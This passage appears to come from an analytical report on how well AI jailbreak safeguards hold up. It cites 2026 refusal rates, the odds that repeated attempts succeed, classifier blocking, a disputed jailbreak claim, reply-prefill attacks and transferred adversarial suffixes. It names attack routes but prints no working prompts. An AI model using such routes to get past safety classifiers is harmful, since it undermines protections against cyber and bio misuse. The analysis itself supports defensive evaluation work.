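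OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a model that refuses most single prompts can still be poorly protected against a persistent attacker. OpenAI therefore also relies on account monitoring and on classifiers, including some that read activations.

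Anthropic puts more weight on the whole system in its reports. In June 2026, it described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its Fable 5 model as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, but that Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure can't be extended to new ones.

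For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It chose a wide safety margin for the classifiers, so they also block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. These statements do not distinguish transferred suffixes from other attacks.

The weakness at the start of the reply also still matters for safeguards. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but was slightly more susceptible when a tester wrote the beginning of its reply. This attack doesn't need a suffix or transfer from another model.

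Anthropic could isolate the effect of external safeguards unusually well by trying the same transferred suffixes on two of its current models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Any difference in the suffixes' success would have to come from those safeguards, because the underlying model's gradients, refusal directions and representations are the same.
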